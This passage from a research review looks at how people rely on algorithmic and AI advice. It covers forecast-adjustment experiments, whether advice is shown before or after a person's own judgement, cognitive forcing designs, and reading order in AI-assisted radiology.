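The students under the ban made about a quarter fewer changes than the control group. For every hundred forecasts, they made seven fewer helpful changes and only two fewer harmful ones, so a manager who only counted overrides would have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

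Some of the damage came from students who got around the ban by making larger changes. A student who was refused a 20-unit increase based on a rumour, for example, could drop the idea or add 40 units instead. In rumour months, blocked students enlarged their changes two-thirds of the time, and 79 per cent of these enlarged changes failed to improve the forecast. In uneventful months only about a third of blocked students did this, but 93 per cent of their enlarged changes failed to improve it. In promotion months, however, 74 per cent of enlarged changes improved the forecast, because the students' first attempts had been too small.

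The ban also discouraged changes that it would have allowed. In promotion months, students under the ban tried to change 64.9 per cent of forecasts, compared with 76.0 per cent in the control group. With 396 forecasts in each group, that is 44 fewer attempts. Students gave up only 14 changes in those months after the system had blocked them. Perhaps, after a few refusals over trivial changes, they concluded that adjusting was more trouble than it was worth. The planner in the checking model similarly stops looking for errors when overriding is harder.

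The ban did not save time either. Students under it attempted fewer adjustments but spent about as long on each forecast as everyone else. Yet they rated their system as more acceptable to company forecasters (3.35 out of 5) than the students who got advice rated theirs (2.85). This suggests that how much users like a restriction is a weak guide to whether it helps them.

The advice was sound, but students often rejected it. When advised against a change in a month without a promotion, they made it anyway more than 77 per cent of the time. They were more willing to follow advice to make a change, and did so in 48 per cent of cases. Of these prompted changes, 61 per cent improved the forecast, compared with 80 per cent of the unprompted changes that the same group made in promotion months. The advice shifted decisions in the right direction but did not significantly improve accuracy.

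### Why asking for a reason worked better

The case for the ban on small adjustments came from a correlation in company records, where large adjustments did well. Fildes and Goodwin plausibly suggest that forecasters tend to make a large change only when they have reliable information, because senior managers may notice if it goes wrong. But when the system allowed only large adjustments, students could make them without such information.

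The students' results support this. In rumour months, only 12 per cent of the changes large enough to pass the ban at the first attempt improved the forecast, compared with 30 per cent of all the control group's changes in those months. Filtering by size seems to have selected some of the worst changes. A small response to a doubtful rumour may happen to bring the forecast closer to the actual result, but a large one easily overshoots even when the direction is right.

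Requiring a reason is a more direct check for what makes a change worthwhile. Someone who knows about a promotion can answer honestly, while someone with a vague feeling has to invent a reason or think again. Forecasters also have no motive to exaggerate a change, because one who is determined to add 20 units can select any reason and add 20. At worst, a false reason lets through a change that she would have made anyway.

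Fildes and colleagues suggest that Goodwin's reason list may have worked either by making people reflect on whether they had grounds for a change or simply by adding effort. They draw on research by Payne and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of a strategy against the accuracy they expect from it. Adjusting a forecast can be as easy as clicking on a graph, so even a small extra task could discourage people from doing it. In the threshold model, added effort stops people from making changes they expect to help little, whereas reflection can correct their expectations.

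Goodwin's default gives some support to the effort explanation, because it reduced damaging changes even though requesting a change took only a little work and no justification. But the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" might also make people pause and think. The reason list added more work and more cause for reflection, so either could explain its additional effect. Comparing the list with an equally tedious task unrelated to reasons would help to separate the two. If effort explains most of the effect, a company could get much the same benefit from a confirmation button, and it shouldn't expect the recorded reasons to be especially thoughtful.

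The Sydney students who received advice also had to press a button to confirm a change, but most of them pressed it. One difference is that, with Goodwin's default, people faced the question before they had chosen a new number, whereas the students saw the warnings after deciding to make a change. Goodwin and colleagues suspect that some students resented having their decision challenged after they had made it, and propose giving the guidance earlier. They also suggest that a terse warning is less persuasive than a colourful story. In one of their rumours, a colleague passed on a forecast of heavy rain while admitting that such forecasts might be unreliable. In an older experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which Fildes and colleagues cite, users remained overconfident in their own judgement even when the system challenged them.

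The contrast between reasons and bans still comes from comparing separate experiments with different participants and tasks. Rumours would be a hard test for a reason list, because planners could give a rumour as their reason. If the list had included "information from the sales team", it would probably have allowed many of the changes that did harm in Sydney. Requiring a typed explanation that a manager reads might stop more of those changes, but it might also stop the lemonade planner from acting on the festival.

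Letting people help produce forecasts is another way to make them accept the results. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment in which users changed such forecasts less often. But the users had often chosen poor settings for the software, so they were more willing to accept their own bad forecasts than better ones from the system. Brief explanations of the software's forecasts worked better, improving accuracy in two studies that the same paper cites.

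### How acceptance changes with experience

A planner who uses a system for months sees which of its recommendations turn out well. Students in the Sydney experiment could do some of this, because they saw each month's demand before making the next forecast. The system had to intervene less often as the session went on, particularly in the ban group, but those students had mostly learned to avoid the refusals. Any benefit of the ban and the advice to the students' decisions appeared in the early months and didn't grow, and any later improvement was no greater than in the control group.

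In Roth and colleagues' study of repeated choices, acceptance of the pre-selected option fell from about 90 per cent to 38 per cent by the third round when the recommendation protected against a rare loss. When the option was only labelled as recommended, acceptance fell to about a quarter within twenty rounds, then slowly rose to around 40 per cent. The speed of the fall surprised the researchers, who had preregistered a prediction of steady, linear change.

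Participants who ignored the label and chose at random would have taken the recommended option half the time. Acceptance well below 50 per cent means that many people were avoiding the option because it was recommended. Some of the initial trust survived, because those who accepted the recommendation in the first two rounds were somewhat more likely to accept it in the last twenty (the correlations were 0.35 and 0.27 in the two experiments). The participants who reacted most strongly to the latest round were no more likely than others to reject the default at the end, so the fall in acceptance was probably not due to a few people with very short memories.

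An equivalent for the drinks wholesaler would be software that adds fifty crates to every order in case of a rare surge in demand. In most weeks the extra crates sit in the warehouse, and the planner can see that a smaller order would have been enough. In the tenth week they would prevent an expensive shortage, but by then she may well have stopped accepting the software's figure, even if it is pre-filled. Requiring a reason for changing the figure might keep her accepting it for longer, although Roth and colleagues didn't test this. Telling her what the extra crates are for seems at least as promising.

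The experiment isolates this kind of learning by leaving out almost everything else. Participants saw no mention of an algorithm on the screen and had no information of their own about a particular round. They also saw what both options would have paid. A planner doesn't always get that comparison, because if she orders too little and sells out, she can't tell from the sales figures how much more she could have sold.

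### What simulated demand can reveal

The Sydney data illustrate why it helps to know the truth. Goodwin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the simulated demand, including noise, which is the only comparison a real company can make.

| Average error, all months | Control | Small changes banned | Advice given | Software's forecast, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the signal | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
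| Against demand including noise | 25.1% | 25.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |

A company with only the second row would conclude that the ban did almost no harm and that the advice cut errors by almost three percentage points. Measured against the signal, the ban made forecasts considerably worse and the advice made no difference. The noise came from only four simulated series, which many students shared, so recruiting more students would not have averaged it out. By chance, the noise may have suited some groups' habits better than others'. The signal is the fairer standard because nobody can forecast noise, but the two measures disagree enough to justify caution about small differences in accuracy in company data.

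Simulation also lets researchers classify every change to a forecast as helpful or harmful, and test different designs on people forecasting the same months. In a company, forecasters decide when to intervene, which is why large changes came to look beneficial.

These experiments are less good at measuring the value of knowledge that the software lacks. The students had all the useful information on their screens, including the typical effect of a promotion, whereas a real planner may also know, for example, which supermarket always puts the lemonade at the back. Armstrong et al. cite a review by Sanders and Ritzman in which adjustments improved forecasts in six of the eight studies where the people making them knew the business, but in only one of the seven where they didn't. Experiments with students are therefore likely to show how well a design prevents careless changes, but to understate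 the loss of accuracy when it deters an expert.

Many of the Sydney undergraduates had spent 12 or 18 months in industrial training, and Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that students can stand in for managers in tasks like this. The students spent about 14 to 22 seconds on each forecast, probably close to the pace of a planner with four hundred products. Ten of them lowered at least four of their nine promotion forecasts, even though promotions raise sales, and two never changed a forecast. The results were similar without these twelve. The rumours the students received did not come from a senior manager, whereas a company forecaster may feel obliged to act on what the sales director says.

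The students were not paid for accuracy. Goodwin and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which money made no difference to forecasts, but more recent evidence on AI advice suggests that payment can matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, when participants had AI advice, having money at stake made them more likely to override it and more accurate. Without the advice, the stakes had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The advice also made people much less willing to withhold judgement, and the incentives didn't significantly weaken that effect. These experiments displayed the advice rather than pre-selecting it, so they don't directly test a default. (Green and Chen's experiments on the order of advice include a design that fills in the algorithm's estimate beforehand.) The 2026 results do suggest that people with something to lose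 override differently from unpaid volunteers, and perhaps better. If so, requiring extra effort to override could seem harmless among students but deter more good changes among professionals.

Armstrong and colleagues prefer that experts estimate the effect of a special event before seeing the software's forecast, and that the two be combined afterwards. Goodwin and colleagues also thought this order was worth testing, with no further changes allowed once the forecast is shown.

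## Experiments on seeing the advice before or after judging

In research on advice, it is standard to have participants make their own estimate before they see the advice. Psychologists developed this method, which they call the judge-advisor procedure, to study advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Since about 2020, many researchers have used an AI as the advisor.

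In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at a photograph of a face and moved a slider to show how likely it was that the person was over 21. The slider had no starting value, to limit anchoring. A message then gave the AI's view, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and reminded participants that they could change their answer but didn't have to. They did this 160 times.

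### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the advice moved someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the lemonade planner first writes 1,500 crates, then sees the software's 1,200 and settles on 1,400. Her weight of advice is (1,400 − 1,500) / (1,200 − 1,500) = 0.33, because she moved a third of the way towards the software's figure. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it fully has a weight of 1. Neither weight is always best. If the festival goes ahead and demand is 1,500, the planner's best weight was 0.

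The formula is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and its result can be misleading if the two are close. A planner who starts at 1,210 and ends at 1,220 has a weight of −1, although she hardly moved. Researchers therefore leave out some cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, reports an average weight of 0.51 after dropping those with a zero denominator.

When people see the advice before judging, researchers cannot compute the weight they gave it, because there is no initial estimate. If a planner sees 1,200 and then orders 1,400, she may have come down from 1,500, gone up from 1,300, or planned 1,400 all along. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) replaced the missing estimate with the average answer of a separate group who saw no advice. This works for averages over many randomly assigned people,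 but it can mislead about any one of them. If planners without advice order 1,500 on average, a planner who always meant to order 1,300 gets a weight of 0.67 even if she never looked at the software's recommendation of 1,200.

When people choose between options, researchers count switches instead. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) records how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. These measures also need a first answer. They don't cover cases where the first answer and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

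Researchers can make a cruder comparison, whether people see the advice before or after judging, by counting over-reliance and under-reliance in the final answers only. These counts include people who would have made the same mistake without the advice, but random assignment should spread those people evenly across the designs.

### Pre-filled answers and first predictions

Green and Chen's 2019 experiment directly compared pre-filling the answer with asking participants to make a prediction before seeing the advice. Online participants each read short profiles of 40 people and gave their predictions in steps of ten percentage points. 1,156 participants predicted how likely defendants were to fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 predicted how likely borrowers were to fail to repay a loan. All the defendants had been released and all the loans issued, so Green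 and Chen knew the actual outcomes.

They scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)² and paid participants accordingly. A participant who gave a defendant a 70 per cent risk of missing court scored 0.91 if the defendant missed court and 0.51 if he did not.

Participants saw a risk tool's prediction in one of several ways, or not at all. In the "Default" condition, the tool's prediction was already filled in, and participants could change it. In the "Update" condition, participants made a prediction, saw the tool's, and then predicted again. Other groups saw the tool's prediction on its own, saw it with an explanation, or saw it and then learned the actual outcome after each case.

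| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Tool's prediction displayed | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Predict first: before seeing the tool's prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Predict first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Displayed, with outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen give the pre-filled group's score only on a chart. That group did better than people without advice, but did not differ significantly from people who saw the tool's prediction beside an empty form. Pre-filling saved participants only one click, and they did not have to justify changing the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about the real-life counterpart Green and Chen mention, in which courts treat the tool's answer as the presumed decision and judges must explain departures from it.

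People scored best in both settings when they made their own prediction before seeing the tool's. This closed 60 per cent of the gap between unaided people and the tool for defendants and 82 per cent for loans, compared with 46 and 68 per cent when they were simply shown the tool's prediction. But the advantage was tiny (Cohen's d of 0.03 and 0.05).

Participants who predicted first did better than the no-advice group even before they saw the tool's prediction for the case in front of them. Their first predictions accounted for about two-thirds of their total gain over that group for defendants and three-quarters for loans. Green and Chen conclude that the tool had trained them. By comparing their own number with the tool's in each case, they learned something about the next one. A planner who writes down her own figure every week could learn from the software in the same way.

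There is less evidence that predicting first helped people catch the tool's mistakes. They gave its good predictions no more weight than its bad ones. In both settings, participants who happened to see more accurate predictions rated the tool as less accurate. Across all the designs, groups that matched the tool's answer more often tended to be more accurate.

Predicting first did narrow a racial gap. Participants who were shown the tool's prediction from the start departed from it towards higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones, an average difference of 2.3 percentage points. Among those who predicted first, the difference was 0.6 points. Green and Chen also found that predicting first greatly reduced the gap in how strongly the tool influenced predictions about the two groups. That comparison is less reliable because, for people who predicted first, they measured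 influence from each person's own first prediction, which excluded any bias already in it.

### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing designs. Participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion in one, waited 30 seconds for it in another, and clicked a button to request it in the third. In each task, participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained both choices. For a quarter of the meals, it picked the wrong ingredient to replace, one that had little carbohydrate.

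Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them also displayed a warning when the AI's confidence was low. Some participants had no AI. Each of the 199 people in the analysis tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each.

| Share of meals | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose its ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
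| AI wrong: person found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: right ingredient and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing cut over-reliance on the wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points but did not make people more accurate overall. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people rejected right advice, but the averages allow a rough calculation. Users of the forcing designs found the right ingredient in only 57 per cent of all meals, so they must have found it in about 67 per cent of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent when the suggestion appeared at once. Their accuracy seems to have risen by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and fallen by about five on the rest, leaving the overall average nearly unchanged. With an AI that was wrong more often, the same design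 would have improved overall accuracy.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people in the forcing designs still did worse than people without the AI, finding the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time compared with 49 per cent. If those who judged first started out about as accurate as the unaided group, many of them must have found the right ingredient and then abandoned it.

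Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent in the upper half and from 50 to 37 per cent in the lower half, where the drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. The evidence for this is thin, because a significant result in only one half doesn't show that the halves differ. When the AI was wrong, the upper half improved by 21 points at finding the right ingredient and the lower half by 17. The upper half disliked the forcing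 designs more than the lower half did.

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations on 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar, and found that they reduced over-reliance. But in an experiment with 373 participants described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. Giving advice only on request has a further drawback when the advice is good, because people may not ask for it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants requested advice much less often when money was at stake. The mixed results seem to justify the caution urged in a 2022 blog post, *When are cognitive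 forcing functions interesting*, about claims that such a small nudge has a big effect.

### Advice before or after the evidence

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested whether forming an opinion without writing it down is enough to weaken the effect of later advice. They used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize. Nearly everyone promises to split, but 46 per cent steal.

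Online participants watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. An algorithm trained on faces and speech flagged four of the clips, two as very likely to end in stealing and two as very unlikely. Three of the four flags were correct, though participants were not told how accurate the algorithm was. One group of 202 people saw each flag before the clip. Another 191 watched the clip, thought about their guess, and saw the flag on the next screen, where they entered their answer. A control group of 204 saw no flags.

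Early flags made the difference between participants' estimates for the two kinds of flagged clip more than five times as large, and made their guesses more accurate. Late flags had a significantly weaker effect on estimates and no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw the flag late also became more confident in their own ability, and mostly said they had relied on their own view. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people look for evidence that fits whatever they learned first. People who see the flag early would then look for evidence in the clip that supports it, while those who see it late would weigh it against an impression they already hold.

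The case against judging first is that the algorithm was better than the participants, and those who formed their own view first used it less. The same mechanism would presumably make an early flag more harmful when it is wrong.

Green and Chen found the opposite ranking, perhaps because their participants saw the tool's prediction in all 40 cases and could learn from it, whereas people can learn very little from four flags in 20 clips. Timing may also explain some disagreements among older studies. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy list 13 of these. Advice influenced people in all nine studies that gave it early and in none of the four that gave it late. But the studies also differ in many other ways, including their participants, who range from radiologists to restaurant inspectors.

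In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for the AI summaries that shops place above customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other source. The order of the two sources was random. The researchers edited each of Amazon's summaries into a positive and a negative version, so the summary and the reviews sometimes contradicted each other.

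The summary moved people's attitude to the product about 0.9 points in its direction on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it after. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, particularly when they came first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. A shopper who reads the summary first can therefore still correct her impression if she goes on to read the reviews.

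Participants underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16 per cent of cases, but it moved their opinions more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent. There was no correct opinion about the dog leash, so Wang and colleagues measured influence rather than error, and a summary with more influence may have informed people better or misled them more.

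### The cost of changing one's mind

Recording an answer before seeing advice gives people a position to defend. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved reasoning puzzles, rated their confidence from one to five, and then saw the AI's answer. When the answers differed, participants with higher initial confidence were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). If that ratio applies to each point on the scale, one more point of confidence would turn an even chance of switching into a 37 per cent chance. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so the result does not merely reflect good solvers trusting their own answers. However, the analysis covers only 206 answers from 27 people, and the researchers decided on it after seeing the data.

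Changing an answer in front of others may be harder still. In judgement-first order, the planner's manager can see that she wrote 1,500 and then gave way to the software. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, studied this worry about how one looks to others. He asked 220 people to classify 50 blurred images of things such as a bear or an oven. They chose an answer, saw a suggestion from an AI they knew was right 85 per cent of the time, and could then switch to it.

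Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half were told that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This group switched in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds, down from 44 per cent, and their final accuracy was 78.2 per cent instead of 80.9. Their first answers were as accurate as everyone else's, so the loss came from switching less often. For every ten switches they avoided, they lost a net of about six correct answers (2.7 divided by 4.5).

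Exploratory results suggest that the effect was concentrated among the roughly 84 participants from ethnic minorities, which is a small sample. Almog always gave the advice second so that it was possible to tell who followed it. The experiment had no advice-first group, so it can't establish that observation does less harm when people see the advice from the start, though it would certainly be harder to tell whether they followed it.

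People sometimes give up their first answer readily. Almog's unobserved group switched 79 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them. Their own first answers were right less than half the time, and they knew that the AI was much better. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found far more resistance across ten datasets covering subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes, fake reviews and rearrest. People adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and they kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

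In every thousand cases, the AI correctly contradicted people about 210 times and wrongly contradicted them about 130 times. People rejected about 139 of the right recommendations and 104 of the wrong ones. They gave in to right advice more often than to wrong advice (34 against 20 per cent), but the AI was right in most disagreements, and the difference was too small to offset this.

Berger and colleagues did not compare the two orders, so their figures don't show that recording an answer caused the resistance. Green and Chen did compare them, but their score combines over-reliance and under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues report only the wrong advice that people followed. Le and colleagues measured both errors in their house-price experiment, but they hid the recommendation altogether instead of delaying it. Their review includes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that found no significant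 difference in accuracy between the two orders. On this evidence, judging first probably reduces over-reliance in some tasks, but the claim that it adds little under-reliance is untested. Reader studies with clinicians come closer to testing that claim.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people are poor at deciding when to accept advice, an organisation could stop asking them to. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

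The result is a majority vote of two people and an AI. Let *p* be each person's chance of being right and *m* the AI's. If their errors are independent, the chance that the vote is right is

*pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + *pm*(1 − *p*).

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong and the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.8, the vote is right 82.6 per cent of the time, which is better than either person or the AI alone. If the people are only guessing (*p* = 0.5), the vote's accuracy falls to 65 per cent, and the organisation would do better to follow the AI.

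Berger and colleagues tested the idea by recombining answers that people had already given without advice. The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In all ten, the vote was more accurate than people who were shown the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average. It did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which people alone were right 51 per cent of the time.

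The improvement came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, not from catching more of its errors. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, about twice as often as advised people accepted the same correction. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for advised people. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a second person may make the same mistake as the AI.

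The vote was about 10 percentage points more accurate than giving advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear if the AI were right only about 53 per cent of the time. An organisation that mainly fears rare but serious errors by the algorithm might reasonably prefer giving advice, since the people advised tend to stick to their own judgement.

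The comparison also favours the vote because it uses a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, whereas the advised person works alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra labour and not from independence. A fairer test would spend the same money on a second advised person. The tiebreakers in the data also didn't know they were breaking ties, and real ones might take more care or guess which answer the AI gave. In a working system, no second person would check a wrong answer that the first person and the AI agreed on.

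## Reading order in medical imaging

Since the 1990s, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious spots on scans, and they name its roles by reading order. When the software is a *second reader*, the radiologist first reads the scan alone, then sees the marks and may revise the reading (judgement-first order). A *concurrent reader* shows its marks during the radiologist's first reading (advice-first order). A *first reader* examines the scans before anyone else. The radiologist may then check only what it picked out, or the software may sort the scans and clear those that look normal. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, noted that nobody had yet licensed systems that leave the radiologist only to check the AI's results.

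### From second reader to concurrent reader

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial system for mammograms in 1998, for use after the radiologist had finished an initial reading. The safety argument for this order is that a radiologist who has already searched the whole image can't have skipped the parts that the software left unmarked.

The early programs, known as computer-aided detection or CAD, were notorious for false marks, according to *Interpretation time for screening mammography*. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The software marked an average of 2.8 places per case and marked something in 82 per cent of the cases without cancer. With it, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers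 they caught) rose from 32 to 42 per cent, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled for more tests also rose, from 17 to 24 per cent.

Going back over every scan to accept or dismiss marks also takes time. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of software that looks for small lumps in the lungs on CT scans. The software added 78 seconds per scan when used as a second reader and saved 11 seconds when used as a concurrent reader. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the interval for concurrent reading runs from eight minutes saved to eight minutes added. However, the European guide cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than second reading, with slightly worse performance.

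The strongest claims about saving time come from studies of tomosynthesis, a kind of mammogram that produces a stack of images to scroll through. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that concurrent AI cut reading time by 44 to 55 per cent in one study. A review by Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) first printed a 29 per cent reduction as an increase, then corrected it in *Correction*. Vendors were involved in this research. The senior author of another study that AuntMinnie covered, with 24 readers and 260 cases, was a vice president of iCAD, which sells such software. AI may save little time with ordinary mammograms. In a 2025 study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms took about 30 seconds per case with or without AI.

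It is harder to establish whether concurrent or second reading finds more disease. In Singh and colleagues' review, radiologists found 80 to 84 per cent of lung nodules with concurrent software and 38 to 86 per cent with software as a second reader. But these figures come from different programs, patients and readers, and the second-reader studies include much older software. The review appeared in October 2026, but its newest study dates from 2022, so it provides little evidence about how order matters with current systems.

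Second-reader studies can also overstate how much the software helps, because the radiologist looks at the scan twice and might have found more the second time anyway. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which analyses 227 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, acknowledges this problem in one of its three designs, where 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. A fair comparison would have another group read the cases twice without AI.

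### A provisional answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for the pet-healthcare company Mars. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, including a red triangle beside any finding the AI scored at 60 per cent or higher. The other eight recorded provisional answers before clicking a button to see the AI's results, and could then revise their answers.

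| | AI shown at once | Provisional answer first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% | – |
| Findings flagged by the AI that people reported | 71% | 65% | – |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Sensitivity (present findings reported) | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Specificity (absent findings left out) | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| Clearer findings, AI right: accuracy | 96% | 94% | – |
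| Clearer findings, AI wrong: accuracy | 62% | 66% | – |

Accuracy is a crude measure here because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present. The form started with every finding set to "absent", so someone who left it unchanged would have scored 93 per cent, more than either group.

The last two rows separate over-reliance from under-reliance, which few experiments on order do. They cover findings on which radiologists usually agree, so the right answer is less disputed. Participants were four points more accurate when they gave a provisional answer first and the AI was wrong, but two points less accurate when they did so and the AI was right. If those differences are real, showing the AI's answer at once gives better overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. With 19 participants, the differences could easily be due to chance, but they count against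 the idea that judging first reduces over-reliance without lowering accuracy when the AI is right.

The radiologists who answered first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those that disagreed with the AI. Some of this resistance was reasonable, because only about half of the AI's flags were correct. But these radiologists also reported many findings that the AI had not flagged, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that at least four in five of those were absent according to the panel of experts who had labelled the X-rays. They withdrew only 18 of them. (The panel members often disagreed with one another too, so some of these "errors" are debatable.)

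People who judge first do not always keep to their answers. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions*, they still moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, and apparently further under time pressure. Changing a numerical estimate may feel like a smaller concession than reversing a diagnosis. The veterinary radiologists also had 33 answers to reopen, which may have discouraged changes.

The order made less difference for findings that would need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67 per cent of those who saw the flag at once reported the finding, compared with 65 per cent of those who first gave their own answer. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more of their own effort into the critical diagnoses.

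Participants could also say they would want a colleague's opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's output at once asked for a second opinion 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who answered first. For critical findings the rates were 22 and 9 per cent. The estimates are imprecise because some radiologists never asked, but they suggest that judging first has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. Disagreement with the AI is a useful warning that a case is difficult, and participants who had already answered seem to have paid less attention to it.

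Surprisingly, the radiologists who answered first took no longer on average than the other group, about 190 seconds per image, though reading speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Those who answered first felt that the AI helped less with their speed, and found it useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues propose, but did not test, keeping the AI visible from the start and requiring a written reason, or a second radiologist, when someone contradicts a high-confidence AI result about a critical finding.

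### Wrong advice and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists sorted mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

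| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the experts were wrong more often than right. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to them. Some of the 12 may have been hard to read. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI, in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 60 to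 47 per cent among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers.

An AI may do more harm by failing to mark a cancer than by marking a healthy spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 University of Nottingham study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial product. With the AI, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent on the 14 cancers that it missed, but their specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent on the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. The AI displayed a score with each mark, so a low score may have reassured readers about spots that would otherwise have worried them.

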